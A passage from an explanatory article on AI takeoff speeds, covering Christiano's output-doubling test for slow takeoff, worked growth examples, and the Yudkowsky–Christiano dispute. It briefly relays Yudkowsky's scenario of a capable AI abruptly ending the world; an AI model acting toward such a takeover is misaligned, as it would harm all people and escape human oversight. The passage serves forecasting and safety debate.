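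A low measurement isn't conclusive either, since the loop may get stronger as AI takes over more of the research. Cunningham and colleagues stress that their condition applies to one moment, because the quantities in it can rise or fall over time. They would still consider a self-sustaining acceleration notable even if it were temporary.

### Christiano's definition of slow takeoff

The idea of comparing time windows predates these models. A "takeoff" is the transition from AI having little influence on the world to AI having an overwhelming influence. The philosopher Nick Bostrom classified takeoffs by their total length, from minutes or days for a fast one to decades or centuries for a slow one. AI Impacts, a research project on the future of AI, points out that it is often unclear when a takeoff in this sense has happened.

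Christiano proposed a more precise test in 2018. A takeoff is slow if world output doubles over some complete four-year interval before it first doubles within one year. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before the first two-year doubling. A takeoff can count as slow however fast growth eventually becomes, as long as the world first spends several years growing at an intermediate speed. A four-year doubling means growth of about 19% a year, compared with roughly 3% today.

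*A slow takeoff might still look fast* considers a simple case where AI can replace human workers perfectly, so world output is human output plus AI output. If AI output triples every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 100% to 300% of human output. In the four years before that, AI output grows from almost nothing to 100% of human output, which is enough to double world output when combined with ordinary growth in human output. The takeoff is slow because this four-year doubling comes before the first one-year doubling.

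If AI output instead grows tenfold every year, world output first doubles within a year when AI output goes from 12.5% to 125% of human output. In the previous four years, AI added only about an eighth to world output. This takeoff is fast even though AI output grows at a constant exponential rate.

A curve with a singularity can even count as a slow takeoff. Suppose world output is inversely proportional to the time left before the singularity. Output doubles between eight and four years before the singularity, and its first one-year doubling starts two years before the singularity. The four-year doubling comes first, so the curve passes Christiano's test.

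Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher who has long warned about the dangers of advanced AI, objects to the choice of world output. In Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021), he expects the economy to stay close to its usual trend until a sufficiently capable AI abruptly ends the world. He thinks regulation and slow adoption would keep weaker systems from affecting output much. His example is vaccines, which researchers can already design in a day but take far longer to reach patients. Christiano thinks a slightly weaker AI would already transform the economy almost as much as the most powerful one. Yudkowsky replies that a system with 95% of the necessary technology need not have even 10% of the effect, and cites the difference between chimpanzees and humans as evidence.

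That dispute is about how capabilities turn into economic output, which the software models leave out. Cunningham and colleagues allow for a similar gap by separating the narrow skills that improve algorithms from the broader ones that most of the economy needs. If the narrow skills improve first, software could make its largest jump in a year when world output grew by the usual 3%.
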